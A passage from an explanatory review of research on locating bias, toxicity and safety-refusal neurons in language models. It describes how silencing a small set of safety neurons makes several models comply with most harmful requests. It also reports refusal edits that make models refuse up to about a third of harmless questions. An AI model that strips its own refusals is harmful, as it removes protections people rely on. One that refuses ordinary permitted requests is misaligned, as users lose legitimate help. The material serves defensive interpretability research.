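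Liu and colleagues also compared the original RoBERTa with FairBERTa, its retrained version. The retraining had barely changed the number of bias neurons, but it had moved many of them from the last layers to the earliest. The researchers suspect that the retraining worked because these neurons were now further from the output. If so, the number of bias neurons is a poor measure of how biased a model is.

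Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, also compared paired prompts, using "A woman works as a" and "A man works as a" in Llama-7B. They scored each MLP neuron in both sentences by how much it raises the log probability of a profession such as "nurse", then subtracted one score from the other to cancel out neurons that promote professions regardless of gender. One of the remaining neurons has a value vector that promotes "nurse", "secretary" and "typing". Its activation was 3.39 after "woman" and 0.14 after "man".

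Yu and Ananiadou used 32 professions with a known gender skew and four prompts to pick 18 neurons out of about 352,000, then set those neurons' weights to zero. The average gap in log probability between genders fell by 35.7%, from 1.26 to 0.81. This means a profession was typically 3.5 times as probable for one gender as for the other before the edit, and 2.2 times after it. This is a large effect for so few neurons, but the search and the test used the same professions, and Yu and Ananiadou warn that their data may not represent bias in general.

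### Gender neurons and general neurons

In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) then examined what else such an edit might break. They traced how Llama-7B continues "The nurse is a" and "The guard is a". For the nurse prompt, "woman" was the 15th most probable next word and "man" the 109th. For the guard prompt, "man" was 4th and "woman" 189th. Two kinds of neurons scored highly for both prompts.

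*Gender neurons* respond to the profession. One in layer 20 has a value vector that promotes "herself", "mother" and "woman" and demotes "himself", "son" and "father". Its activation was 1.09 in the nurse sentence and −0.03 in the guard sentence. Other neurons had activations of opposite sign and more similar size, so they promoted feminine words in one sentence and masculine words in the other. These neurons can't be labeled "female" or "male", and silencing one removes both effects.

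*General neurons* are in the earliest layers and are active on the marker that Llama places before every text. Each token position receives information only from earlier positions, so the activations at the marker are the same whether the prompt is about a nurse or a guard. These neurons scored highly because they help raise the probability of common words, including "man" and "woman".

Silencing just two of the general neurons cut accuracy on RACE, a reading test, from 63.5% to 31.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on arithmetic dropped from 51.9% to 7.5%. Silencing the general neurons does this damage by disrupting later neurons that depend on them. Yu and Ananiadou traced the effect on the prompt "3+5=", which the damaged model answered with 1. The activation of a layer-19 neuron that promotes "eight" fell from 3.79 to 0.48, and the activations of two earlier number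 neurons changed sign. Silencing a neuron from the nurse example changed those two activations by less than 1% on average, and the model still answered 8.

The two general neurons still ranked among the top ten for gender bias when their scores were averaged over 1,000 sentences about traits, actions, professions, hobbies and colors. Yu and Ananiadou therefore built an editing method that filters them out. It starts with 150 candidates, including both attention units and MLP neurons, and drops those whose contribution comes from the opening marker. It then silences the remaining candidates one at a time and selects 50 based on how this affects bias and arithmetic.

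They tested the edit on two bias benchmarks not used in the search. Each StereoSet example has a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and a nonsensical sentence. The combined score reaches 100 if a model always ranks the meaningful sentences above the nonsensical one and ranks the stereotypical sentence above the anti-stereotypical one exactly half the time. The WinoGender score is the average difference in how well the model predicts two sentences that differ in gender, so lower is better.

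| Model | StereoSet | WinoGender | ARC Easy (science questions) | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 58.5 → 61.6 | 0.95 → 0.81 | 70.7 → 70.5 | 63.5 → 63.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 58.9 → 58.9 | 1.02 → 0.84 | 70.2 → 69.6 | 63.5 → 63.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1 → 61.0 | 1.16 → 1.05 | 73.2 → 72.6 | 66.0 → 66.5 |
| Llava-7B | 60.0 → 60.3 | 1.17 → 1.10 | 74.2 → 73.5 | 67.0 → 67.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.9 → 61.4 | 0.98 → 0.79 | 76.5 → 74.0 | 65.5 → 65.5 |

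The edit reduced bias only slightly, though it also did little harm. Llama-7B's bias benchmark score rose from 58.5 to 61.6. If the model always preferred sensible answers to nonsensical ones, that would mean it picked the stereotype 69% of the time instead of 71%. WinoGender gaps shrank by 6% to 19%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 sentences with the stereotypes reversed reduced bias more on both benchmarks in all five models, but lowered ARC Easy scores by 2 to 8 points. Arithmetic scores barely changed after the neuron edit, but this is weaker evidence that the edit is safe, because arithmetic was also used to choose the neurons.

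### Single weights and gender-neutral words

In *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues (2024) searched for gender stereotypes in BERT's 110 million individual weights rather than in its neurons. They trained two biased versions of the model on Wikipedia sentences, swapping gendered words where necessary so that one set of sentences fit stereotypes and the other contradicted them. They then pruned the smallest weights from each version and marked the weights that survived in only one. These made up less than 0.5% of the total, which is still up to half a million weights.

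Moving the marked weights toward the other version's values shifted the bias in the expected direction, with only a small rise in perplexity. Changing equally many random weights had little or no effect. This well-controlled experiment shows that changing a small set of weights can be enough to shift the bias. But when weights were chosen by how much their values differed between the versions, the effect kept growing until the edit covered 20% to 40% of them, so the bias wasn't confined to the smallest set.

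The design also made the search easier than it would be in practice. The two versions had trained on the same sentences apart from the swapped words, so most differences between them involved gender. Those differences show where extra training put a stereotype, which may not be where ordinary pretraining puts one. When Lutz and colleagues edited a neutral model trained on separate text, the stereotypical version still worked as a guide, but the anti-stereotypical version gave mixed results.

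All these studies mainly treat gender as binary. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looked for feminine, masculine and neutral neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers selected neurons that were clearly more active on one kind of sentence than on the other two. They then asked each model to rewrite sentences in one form, such as feminine, while they silenced the neurons for the other two.

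The scores are the shares of output words that appear in three lists, which contain 139 masculine, 127 feminine and 112 neutral terms. An edit succeeds if the target share holds steady or rises and the other two fall. The changes were tiny. In the best case for feminine rewriting, with Llama, the feminine share rose by 0.89 percentage points and the masculine share fell by 0.33. On the smaller of the two datasets, Qwen's feminine share rose by 0.07 points. If the rewritten sentences were about as long as the originals, that is three or four more feminine words across all 417 test sentences. Raising one selection threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 turned this gain into a loss of 0.01 points.

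The method's advantage is clearer in human ratings. One rater judged that 85% of the rewrites had the intended gender without the edit and 99% with it, while the other's figures were 87% and 94%. One of them also found that the edit reduced the share of rewrites that preserved the original meaning from 93% to 86%.

For neutral rewriting, the edit met its criterion in only one of four combinations of model and dataset. Vig and colleagues found a similar result in 2020 when they replaced professions with "person" and measured the probability of "they". The effect in GPT-2 was spread much more evenly across the layers than the effect for "he" and "she". Neutral wording may not have neurons of its own. The word lists are also imprecise, since the neutral list includes "manager", "student" and "leader", which can appear in a sentence about a man or a woman.

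### What the bias scores miss

Editing neurons can make a model look fair by damaging its ability to predict text, which removes its stereotypes too. Yu and Ananiadou also tried editing the 50 neurons that an earlier scoring method ranked highest, without first excluding the general ones. Llama-7B's StereoSet score rose to 70.4, far better than with their own method, but its accuracy on arithmetic fell to 2%. In Vicuna-7B, editing the neurons with the largest activations shrank the WinoGender gap from 1.16 to 0.13 but left the model unable to do any arithmetic.

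The benchmarks can also give conflicting results. Lutz and colleagues made two versions of BERT that were biased in opposite directions on WEAT, which tests whether male and female words lie closer to words for science or for art in the model's internal vectors. The versions scored 0.93 and −0.75, where zero means no bias. On StereoSet, where 50 means no bias, they scored 61.0 and 58.9, so both were stereotypical to a similar degree. Lutz and colleagues explain that StereoSet tests many associations they hadn't changed. They also note that other researchers have criticized StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, a similar collection of paired sentences, and they used both only as a supplement.

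Most of these scores compare the probabilities of prepared words or sentences. They don't measure whether a model would give a woman worse career advice or suggest a lower salary, which is the kind of harm that matters most when people rely on the model.

### Whether an edit carries over to another setting

In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct how much a buyer should offer for an item such as a bicycle, and varied only the seller's name. The 64 names included some that Americans strongly associate with Black people, such as Jamal Washington, and some that they strongly associate with white people, such as Hunter Becker. They collected 100 answers for each name and product. The suggested offers to sellers with Black-associated names were lower by an average of 0.59 standard deviations across the ten products, out of 30, with the largest gaps.

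To find the units responsible, Ma and colleagues scored each one by multiplying its activation by its outgoing weights. They took the top 40% for Black-associated names and excluded any that were also in the top 35% for white-associated names. Their "neurons" include units in attention layers, and each set is large, containing at least 5% of all units. They then silenced units identified from the same product, from the other nine products, or from quite different settings (the cost of services, time for hobbies, and household finance).

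| Where they found the units | Gap after silencing neurons | Gap after silencing attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Same product | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Other nine products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Different settings | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Silencing units found on the same product removed the gap. Silencing units found on other products removed about two-thirds of it, and units found in other settings little more than a third. At least 98% of the answers were still plausible prices, though this doesn't measure the model's other abilities. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to a setting, with no universal "bias neuron". They therefore think the companies that deploy a model for a particular use are better placed than its developer to correct the bias.

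The decline may overstate how specific the bias is. To find units that generalize, Ma and colleagues kept only those that appeared in all nine sets, so the more general edits also silenced fewer units. An edit from other settings might have worked better if it had silenced more units. The small overlap between sets is separate evidence that the bias is specific. Units found for a product made up only 12% to 16% of those found in another setting. Two random sets, each containing 5% of all units, would share about 5% of their members, so the overlap is probably more than chance, but most of the units differ.

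Gamboa, Feng and Lee found in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (November 2026) that some edits do carry over. They adapted integrated gap gradients to three instruct models and four languages (English, German, Chinese and Filipino). They found the neurons with CrowS-Pairs and tested them on BBQ, a set of questions about two people from different groups. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". Silencing the neurons lowered the bias score from 0.47 to 0.07 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.60 to 0.47 in Gemma-3-4B and from 0.39 to 0.29 in Olmo-3-7B. Silencing neurons chosen for how selectively they fire on one type of biased sentence lowered it by only 1% to 20%.

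The BBQ score fell 85% in Llama, much more than in the other two models, but a lower score can mean either a fairer model or a damaged one. The score is zero for a model that always answers "unknown", and also for one that picks at random, because random picks favor neither group. Among the languages tested, German improved most in Llama and Gemma but least in Olmo. The transfer is also easier than the one Ma and colleagues attempted, because CrowS-Pairs and BBQ both test well-known stereotypes about groups, whereas the price prompts signal race only through a name.

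If the same neurons carried bias in every setting, different searches should also find them in similar places. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) concludes that bias is "localized rather than diffuse", though it leaves generative models to future work. But *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) found the 200 MLP outputs most closely linked to stereotypes spread over all 12 layers of GPT-2. You and colleagues found gender neurons mainly in the first few layers, while Gamboa and colleagues found bias neurons mainly in the last. Different tasks may explain part of this disagreement. You and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to gendered words in the input, which the model processes early. Gamboa and colleagues looked for neurons that affect which group the model names in its answer, a choice it completes in the final layers.

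## The case for neurons behind refusal and safe answers

Refusal should be easier to trace than bias, because developers add it deliberately after pretraining. When Zhao and colleagues put harmful requests directly to the base versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the models failed to refuse 97% to 100% of them. Safety training makes models refuse more often, so researchers can look for neurons that behave differently before and after it.

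Researchers have also tested safety neurons in more ways than bias neurons. They copied the neurons' activations from a safer model into a less safe one, removed the neurons from a model that refuses, and held them at the values they take on harmful requests. Each change greatly affected how often the model gave harmful answers.

### Copying activations from a safer model

Chen and colleagues made an instruction-trained and a safety-trained version each of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They first trained each base model to follow instructions, using about 110,000 conversations, and then applied DPO with about 42,500 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair was more harmful than the other.

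To find the neurons that safety training had changed, they had the instruction-trained version answer 200 prompts and gave each neuron a change score, the root mean square difference described earlier:

change score = √( (1/T) Σₜ (aₜ − a′ₜ)² )

T is the number of generated tokens, about 40,000, and aₜ and a′ₜ are the neuron's activations on token t before and after safety training. Squaring gives extra weight to large changes. Suppose one neuron's activation changes by 3 on one token out of three, and another's changes by 1 on all three. Both change by 1 on average, but the first neuron scores √(9/3), about 1.7, and the second scores 1. The measure therefore gives higher scores to neurons whose activations change sharply on a few tokens, such as those at the start of a refusal.

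Most neurons hardly changed. In Llama-2, only 876 of them, about 0.26%, had a change score above 0.1.

Chen and colleagues then tested the top-ranked neurons with dynamic activation patching, which works one token at a time. They run the safety-trained model on the text so far and record the chosen neurons' activations. They then run the less safe model on the same text with those activations copied in, and add the token it predicts to the text. They repeat these steps with the longer text until the answer is complete. If the copied activations change the first word of an answer to "Sorry", the input to both models includes that word at the next step, so a small early change can grow into a full refusal.

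On their harmfulness score, where lower is safer, a refusal to help steal an ambulance got about −20 and a list of pranks to play on a senile person got about 23.

The answers became steadily safer as Chen and colleagues patched more neurons. They settled on 20,000, which is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. Their headline result is that patching these neurons recovers over 90% of the effect of safety training, and the 2025 version of the paper, retitled *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, repeats the figure. The scores in the first version allow a closer look. They give these shares of the gap between the instruction-trained and safety-trained versions:

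| Test set | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 102% | 97% | 81% |
| RedTeam | 104% | 87% | 67% |
| HarmBench | 81% | 82% | 71% |
| JailbreakLLMs | 80% | 74% | 77% |

Only three of the twelve results exceed 90%, but a few percent of the neurons accounted for at least two-thirds of the gap in all twelve. The recovery is weaker on HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful content, and on JailbreakLLMs, a collection of prompts for getting around refusals that people had shared online. The search for the neurons used no prompts from the four test sets, so the neurons don't just respond to the wording of one collection. Perplexity rose by no more than 0.1.

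Patching the same neurons in the base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, usually closed 60% to 75% of a larger gap.

The controls are the strongest part of the study. Patching 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect on safety. Chen and colleagues also patched groups of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking, and the effect shrank rapidly as the change scores fell. The result therefore depends on which neurons they patched, not just on how many or in which layers.

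### What the training could change

Chen and colleagues' training method may have made the effect look more concentrated in neurons than it usually is. The method only rescaled neurons' activations, so safety training could act only through MLP neurons. Copying every neuron's activations from the safety-trained version into the instruction-trained one would therefore make the second behave like the first by construction. The experiment can show only how unevenly the effect is spread among the neurons, not whether safety training normally works through neurons or through attention.

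Rescaling may also make change scores uneven across neurons. If training multiplies activations by 1.1, an activation of 5 changes by 0.5 and an activation of 0.1 changes by 0.01, so neurons that are already strongly active will tend to have the highest change scores. Ordinary training can also alter what makes a neuron fire and spread small changes through the attention layers.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how training all of a model's weights, as developers often do, would affect their findings. Still, rescaling produced most of the safety behavior. On BeaverTails, their safety-trained Llama-2 scored −11.8, compared with 2.2 for the base model and −14.0 for Meta's chat version.

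Chen and colleagues also repeated the training five times with different random seeds. The sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%, and they conclude that these neurons already exist in the base model and that safety training uses them. The overlap rules out chance in the training as an explanation for which neurons were found. It is weaker evidence that the neurons are special in any wider sense, because all five runs started from the same pretrained weights and could change only the same scaling factors.

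What the neurons do is still unclear. The toxic neurons that Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2 promote recognizable curses and insults. But the value vectors of the top safety neurons in Llama-2 promote words about food, conjunctions such as "and", or closing brackets, and none of the top words relate to safety. Nobody could have identified these neurons from their value vectors alone, and Chen and colleagues say they have identified which neurons affect safety but not how.

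### Safety and helpfulness in the same neurons

Safety training often makes a model less helpful, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. Chen and colleagues think this happens because safety and helpfulness use many of the same neurons but require different activations from them. For example, if a shared neuron had to have an activation of 1 for a safe answer and 3 for a helpful one (invented figures), no single value would work for both.

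To test this, they trained separate copies of each model on seven sets of preferred and rejected answers, covering safety, helpfulness, reasoning and the extraction of information from text. They then ranked the neurons in each copy by change score. In Llama-2 and Mistral, the rankings for safety and helpfulness were very similar, while those for the other skills were much less similar. Gemma's results were less consistent, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the small size of one of the safety datasets.

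About 15,000 neurons were among the top ones for both safety and helpfulness. Chen and colleagues copied the activations of these shared neurons from the helpfulness-trained model into the safety-trained one, and then did the reverse:

| Model | Helpfulness activations into safety-trained model: harmfulness | Same edit: helpfulness | Safety activations into helpfulness-trained model: harmfulness | Same edit: helpfulness |
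|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +9.7 | +9.3 | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | +7.4 | +7.3 | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-7B | +2.8 | +2.1 | −8.3 | −2.9 |

In all three models, the shared neurons moved safety and helpfulness in opposite directions, as the explanation predicts. But Chen and colleagues measured both on BeaverTails, whose prompts are meant to draw out harmful answers. Refusing such a prompt is safe and, almost by definition, unhelpful, so the test itself creates some of the trade-off. The alignment tax that matters to users is a loss of quality on harmless requests, and only a test on those requests could show that the shared neurons cause it.

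### Predicting a harmful answer

If safety depends on a small set of neurons, their activations might predict whether a model will give a harmful answer. Chen and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a simple classifier to predict whether the answer would be harmful. With 1,500 safety neurons from Llama-2 and training examples from BeaverTails, the classifier averaged 79.4% accuracy on four other datasets. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 55% to 66% of the time, depending on the dataset.

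The comparison with random neurons is less favorable to the localized view. A classifier using 1,500 random neurons, matched by layer, reached 78.8% and did slightly better than the one using safety neurons on three of the four collections. With only 150 neurons, the safety-neuron classifier did slightly better, at 77.8% against 75.0%.

Information about whether the answer will be harmful is evidently available almost everywhere in the network. This is consistent with the patching results, in which random neurons had no effect, because many neurons carry this information but far fewer change the answer when researchers patch them.

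Chen and colleagues also used a classifier of this kind as a safeguard, having the model decline whenever the classifier predicted a harmful answer. The remaining answers were safer on average, including those from models that had already had safety training. But the researchers scored only these remaining answers, so the result doesn't show how many harmless requests the safeguard blocked.

### Removing rows and columns

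Zhao and colleagues instead started with instruct models that already refuse, and looked for the parts necessary for refusal. Their "neurons" are rows or columns of weight matrices, and one counts as a safety neuron only if removing it changes the layer's output by more than a threshold for *every* harmful query in a collection.

The requirement excludes rows that matter for only one topic, such as weapons or self-harm. As Zhao and colleagues added queries, the number of qualifying rows in Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped and then leveled off at about 2,300, which suggests that the remaining rows help process any harmful request.

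These rows may also help process text of any kind. The search used only harmful queries, so it would also select rows that the model needs for every sentence. In Yu and Ananiadou's work on gender bias, removing two neurons badly damaged Llama-7B's reading and arithmetic, and a search like this one could pick up such neurons. Evidence that the rows are specific to safety has to come from the effects of silencing them.

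Zhao and colleagues silenced about 0.5% of the rows and columns in each of three models and compared the result with silencing an equal number chosen at random. The attack success rates below are averages over three sets of harmful requests, and capability is the average accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K.

| Model | Silenced | Attack success rate (%) | Capability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 4.2 | 36.5 |
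| | Random | 6.0 | 35.6 |
| | Safety neurons | 87.2 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 19.0 | 70.6 |
| | Random | 21.9 | 68.4 |
| | Safety neurons | 82.8 | 67.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | 36.7 | 51.4 |
| | Random | 38.6 | 51.5 |
| | Safety neurons | 86.5 | 50.3 |

This is probably the most striking result in favor of the localized view. Llama-2 went from refusing nearly every request to refusing about one in eight, and its accuracy fell by less than two points, only slightly more than from silencing random rows.

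The attack success rates come from a keyword search, which can mistake gibberish for compliance. Such errors are unlikely to explain much here, because a model that produced gibberish would also fail GSM8K, and Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 24.8% to 21.9%. However, the rates don't measure whether the answers would have helped someone with bad intentions.

Zhao and colleagues used a weaker random control than Chen and colleagues did. They matched the number of rows and columns but mention no matching by layer or type of matrix. In Llama-2, 77% of the safety neurons were in attention, while most rows are in MLP layers, so a random draw would have come mostly from different parts of the network. Silencing random attention rows in the same layers might damage refusals far more than silencing rows drawn from the whole model. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that the search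 found a small part of the network that refusal depends on, but not that the individual rows matter.

There is also some evidence that safety neurons overlap with those used for general abilities. Zhao and colleagues applied the same search to Wikipedia text to find the rows the model needs for ordinary language. When they later retrained only the safety neurons outside this group, they reported that too few were left to protect the model fully.

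### Different neurons for different languages

Safety training in English doesn't reliably carry over to other languages, and Zhao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the safety neurons. They repeated their search with harmful queries in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. Usually, fewer than 30% of one language's safety neurons were also safety neurons in another. They conclude that safety doesn't transfer because each language has its own safety neurons.

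An overlap of 30% is low for a mechanism that is supposed to do the same job in every language, but two sets chosen at random, each containing 0.5% of a model's rows, would share only about 0.5% of their members. The result therefore fits a partly shared mechanism at least as well as separate mechanisms for each language.

The search may also have made the sets look more different than they are. It selects rows that matter for every query in a collection, so when all the queries are in Thai, it can also select rows the model uses to process Thai. Zhao and colleagues compared which rows were in each set. A more direct test would silence the English safety neurons and measure whether the model still refuses the same requests in Thai.

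### Testing a million candidates

In *Tripwire*, a separate group, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), tried to select neurons in a statistically rigorous way and then use them to defend a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts written or optimized to get past a model's refusals.

The search covered the rows of the two matrices that expand the vector in each MLP layer, so each hidden unit counts as two candidates. Qwen2.5-7B has about 1.06 million candidates. The search kept a candidate only if its average value at the last token of the prompt was higher for 200 harmful requests than for 200 ordinary instructions.

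They then used Welch's t-test to check whether the difference could be due to chance:

t = (μₕ − μₛ) / √( sₕ²/nₕ + sₛ²/nₛ )

Here μ is the average, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of prompts. The subscripts h and s mark harmful and safe prompts. Suppose a row averages 1.2 on harmful prompts and 1.0 on safe ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. The denominator is 0.05, so t is 4. A value that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

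If none of the million candidate rows were related to harm, about 50,000 would still pass a test that is wrong 5% of the time. *Tripwire* therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter cutoff based on how many candidates have low p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large by chance). Under the procedure's usual assumptions, at most 5% of the rows that pass are expected to be false discoveries.

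A further filter removes rows that are also active on ordinary tasks. The team recorded each row's average on 200 MMLU questions and calculated where it falls between the row's averages for ordinary and harmful requests, as a ratio with a cutoff of 0.5. For example, a row that averages 1 on ordinary instructions, 3 on harmful ones and 1.4 on MMLU has a ratio of (1.4 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 0.2, so it is kept. If the same row averaged 2.4 on MMLU, its ratio would be 0.7 and it would be removed. The team ranked the remaining rows by AUROC and kept the top 2,500, or 5,000 in the larger Qwen2.5-32B, which is 0.14% to 0.36% of the candidates, depending on the model.

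The paper describes the selected neurons as "statistically certified", but the t-test shows only that a row's average differs between two collections of prompts. It doesn't show that the row responds to harm itself or affects refusal. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that also read images, applies the same kind of correction to a more relevant quantity, the change in refusal when one neuron's activation is replaced.

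The test also excluded few neurons on its own. *Tripwire* found that harmful and ordinary requests differ statistically on almost every neuron, so it had to rank the rows and choose how many to keep. The row in the example above passes with t = 4, but if its values follow a bell curve, a harmful request produces a higher value than an ordinary one only about 61% of the time.

### Triggering refusal

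Many defenses try to suppress the neurons that carry harmful content. *Tripwire* argues that this requires large edits, because harmful content can travel through the network by many routes and a new attack may use one that the defense has missed. Triggering a refusal should be easier, since it needs only one reliable signal. *Tripwire* therefore holds each selected row at its average value for harmful requests on every token, so that no wording of the prompt can turn the signal off.

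They tested the edit in two forms. In the gated form, the edit applies only to requests that a classifier, using the selected rows, labels harmful. In the permanent form, the edit is part of the weights and applies to every request. The attack success rates are averages over four automated methods for writing jailbreaks, with GPT-5.4 judging the answers. GPT-5.4 also graded the models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of harmless open-ended questions, from 1 to 10.

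| Model | Edit | Attack success rate | MT-Bench score | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 43.0% | 4.94 | 0.0% |
| | Gated | 1.1% | 4.68 | 2.5% |
| | Permanent | 0.8% | 4.31 | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 33.1% | 6.60 | 0.0% |
| | Gated | 0.5% | 6.48 | 3.1% |
| | Permanent | 0.3% | 4.84 | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 24.1% | 7.40 | 0.0% |
| | Gated | 2.0% | 7.36 | 3.8% |
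| | Permanent | 1.7% | 5.86 | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 17.2% | 8.23 | 0.0% |
| | Gated | 0.8% | 8.14 | 3.8% |
| | Permanent | 0.3% | 7.45 | 17.5% |

The gated form stopped nearly all the attacks and lowered the models' MT-Bench scores by at most about 5%.

The permanent form is the better test of what the neurons do, because the gated form leaves the model unchanged whenever the classifier labels a request harmless. In this setting, holding the rows at their harmful values was enough to stop almost every attack. But the permanently edited models still answered 69% to 88% of the harmless questions, so the decision to refuse must also depend on information about the request that reaches the output by other routes.

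Much of the drop in MT-Bench scores probably comes from unnecessary refusals rather than wider damage. If every refused question got the lowest grade, 1, refusals alone would lower Llama-3.1's score from 6.60 to about 4.85, almost exactly its actual score, and would explain nearly all of Llama-2's drop. They would lower Qwen2.5-7B's score only to 6.60, well above its actual 5.86, so it probably got worse in other ways too. The estimate is rough, because the team counted refusals by searching for words such as "cannot", and Qwen2.5-32B's score fell less than predicted.

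The results only partly support the team's argument that triggering refusal degrades the model less than suppressing harmful content does. TraceRouter, a defense that suppresses neurons along harmful pathways, reduced the attack success rate to between 1.2% and 4.9% in the same tests and scored 4.19, 5.59, 5.92 and 7.35 on MT-Bench for the four models in the order above. The gated form of Tripwire did clearly better. The permanent form, which like TraceRouter affects every request, scored about the same on three models and lower on Llama-3.1. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the classifier that decides when to intervene.

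To test how well Tripwire selects rows, the team applied the same permanent edit to rows that an earlier method had chosen with probes. In Llama-3.1, holding the 10,811 probe-selected rows at their harmful values cut the attack success rate to 0.1% but made the model refuse half of the harmless questions. Editing Tripwire's top 1,000 rows cut the rate to 1.1%, and the model refused only 8.8% of harmless questions. This comparison is hard to interpret because changing ten times as many rows would be expected to do more damage, whichever method chose them. In Llama-2, where the sets were closest in size, the results were also closer. Editing the 3,589 probe-selected rows left an attack success rate of 3.3% with 8.8% of harmless questions refused, compared with 0.8% and 15.0% for Tripwire's 2,503 rows.

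*Tripwire* doesn't report a comparison with random rows, which would be more informative. Almost every row has a different average on harmful requests, so holding any few thousand rows at those averages would move the model's internal state some way toward the state a harmful request produces. Patching random neurons had no effect in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but the patched values came from a safer model rather than from harmful requests, so that result can't show how much of Tripwire's effect depends on the rows it selects.

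## The case that these behaviors are spread over the whole network

Changing a small set of neurons can change a model's behavior, but that doesn't show how much of the behavior those neurons normally account for. Yang and colleagues found that most of DPO's effect on toxicity in GPT-2 comes from neurons other than the toxic ones Lee and colleagues had described.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

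Yang and colleagues trained four models with DPO on Lee and colleagues' pairs of toxic and harmless text. They then set only the toxic neurons in each original model to the average activations those neurons had after DPO. If DPO works by turning these neurons down, the patched model should be about as harmless as the trained one.

In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, a drop of 0.255. Patching the toxic neurons lowered it to 0.488, a drop of 0.008. The toxic neurons therefore account for about 3% of DPO's effect (0.008/0.255).

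This figure depends on which neurons count as toxic, so the researchers used two definitions. The first counts the 256 neurons whose value vectors align most closely with a toxicity probe. This is twice as many as Lee and colleagues used, to allow for larger models, but the original 128 gave similar results. The second counts only neurons whose value vectors promote at least one toxic word among their top ten, as judged by GPT-4o.

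| Model | Neurons that GPT-4o judged toxic | Their share of DPO's effect | Share of the 256 most toxic-aligned neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 59 | 19.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 0.6% | 16.5% |

The shares are highest in GPT-2, the model in which Lee and colleagues developed their account. A fixed number of neurons is also a smaller fraction of a larger model's neurons. For example, 256 neurons are 0.26% of those in GPT-2 medium but only 0.06% of those in Llama. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral has as many neurons as Llama and its share is five times as large.

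In GPT-2, the toxic neurons were 0.26% of all neurons but produced 24% of DPO's effect, about 90 times what they would contribute if every neuron mattered equally. They therefore matter more than most neurons, as the localized view predicts, but they leave at least three-quarters of the effect unexplained.

Other ways of measuring the share give different numbers, all below a third. An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (2024), measured how far each neuron pushes the residual stream along the probe's direction, and attributed 4.9% of the reduction to the toxic neurons. The workshop abstract *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* used the same kind of measurement and found 31.8%.

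### Small shifts in many neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how DPO changed each neuron's push toward toxicity:

change = (m·v − m′·v′) · w

Here m and v are the neuron's average activation and its value vector before DPO, m′ and v′ are the same quantities afterward, and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. A positive result means the neuron pushes less toward toxicity than before.

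After DPO training, only 52% to 58% of the neurons contributed less to toxicity, while the rest contributed more. The typical change in activation was also small, from 0.7% in Llama to 17% in Mistral, and was almost unrelated to how toxic a neuron's value vector was (the correlations were 0.004 or less). DPO evidently shifts nearly all neurons a little, in ways that look random, instead of singling out the toxic ones. Toxicity falls because the helpful shifts slightly outweigh the harmful ones.

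The researchers divided the neurons with helpful shifts into four groups, based on whether each neuron's value vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO.

| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Shift that reduces toxicity | Share of helpful neurons, Llama | Share, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward toxicity | Positive | Down, toward zero | 25.4% | 6.9% |
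| Toward toxicity | Negative | Down, further below zero | 24.4% | 39.1% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Up | 24.6% | 3.2% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Up, toward zero | 25.5% | 50.9% |

Lee and colleagues' account covers only neurons that point toward toxicity and have positive activations. These are a small minority in GPT-2, where 87% of all neurons have negative activations on average.

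Suppose again that the first number in the residual stream measures the lean toward an insult. A toxic-aligned neuron with the value vector (1, 0) and an activation of 0.20 adds 0.20 to that number. If DPO lowers the activation to 0.19, the neuron adds 0.19 instead.

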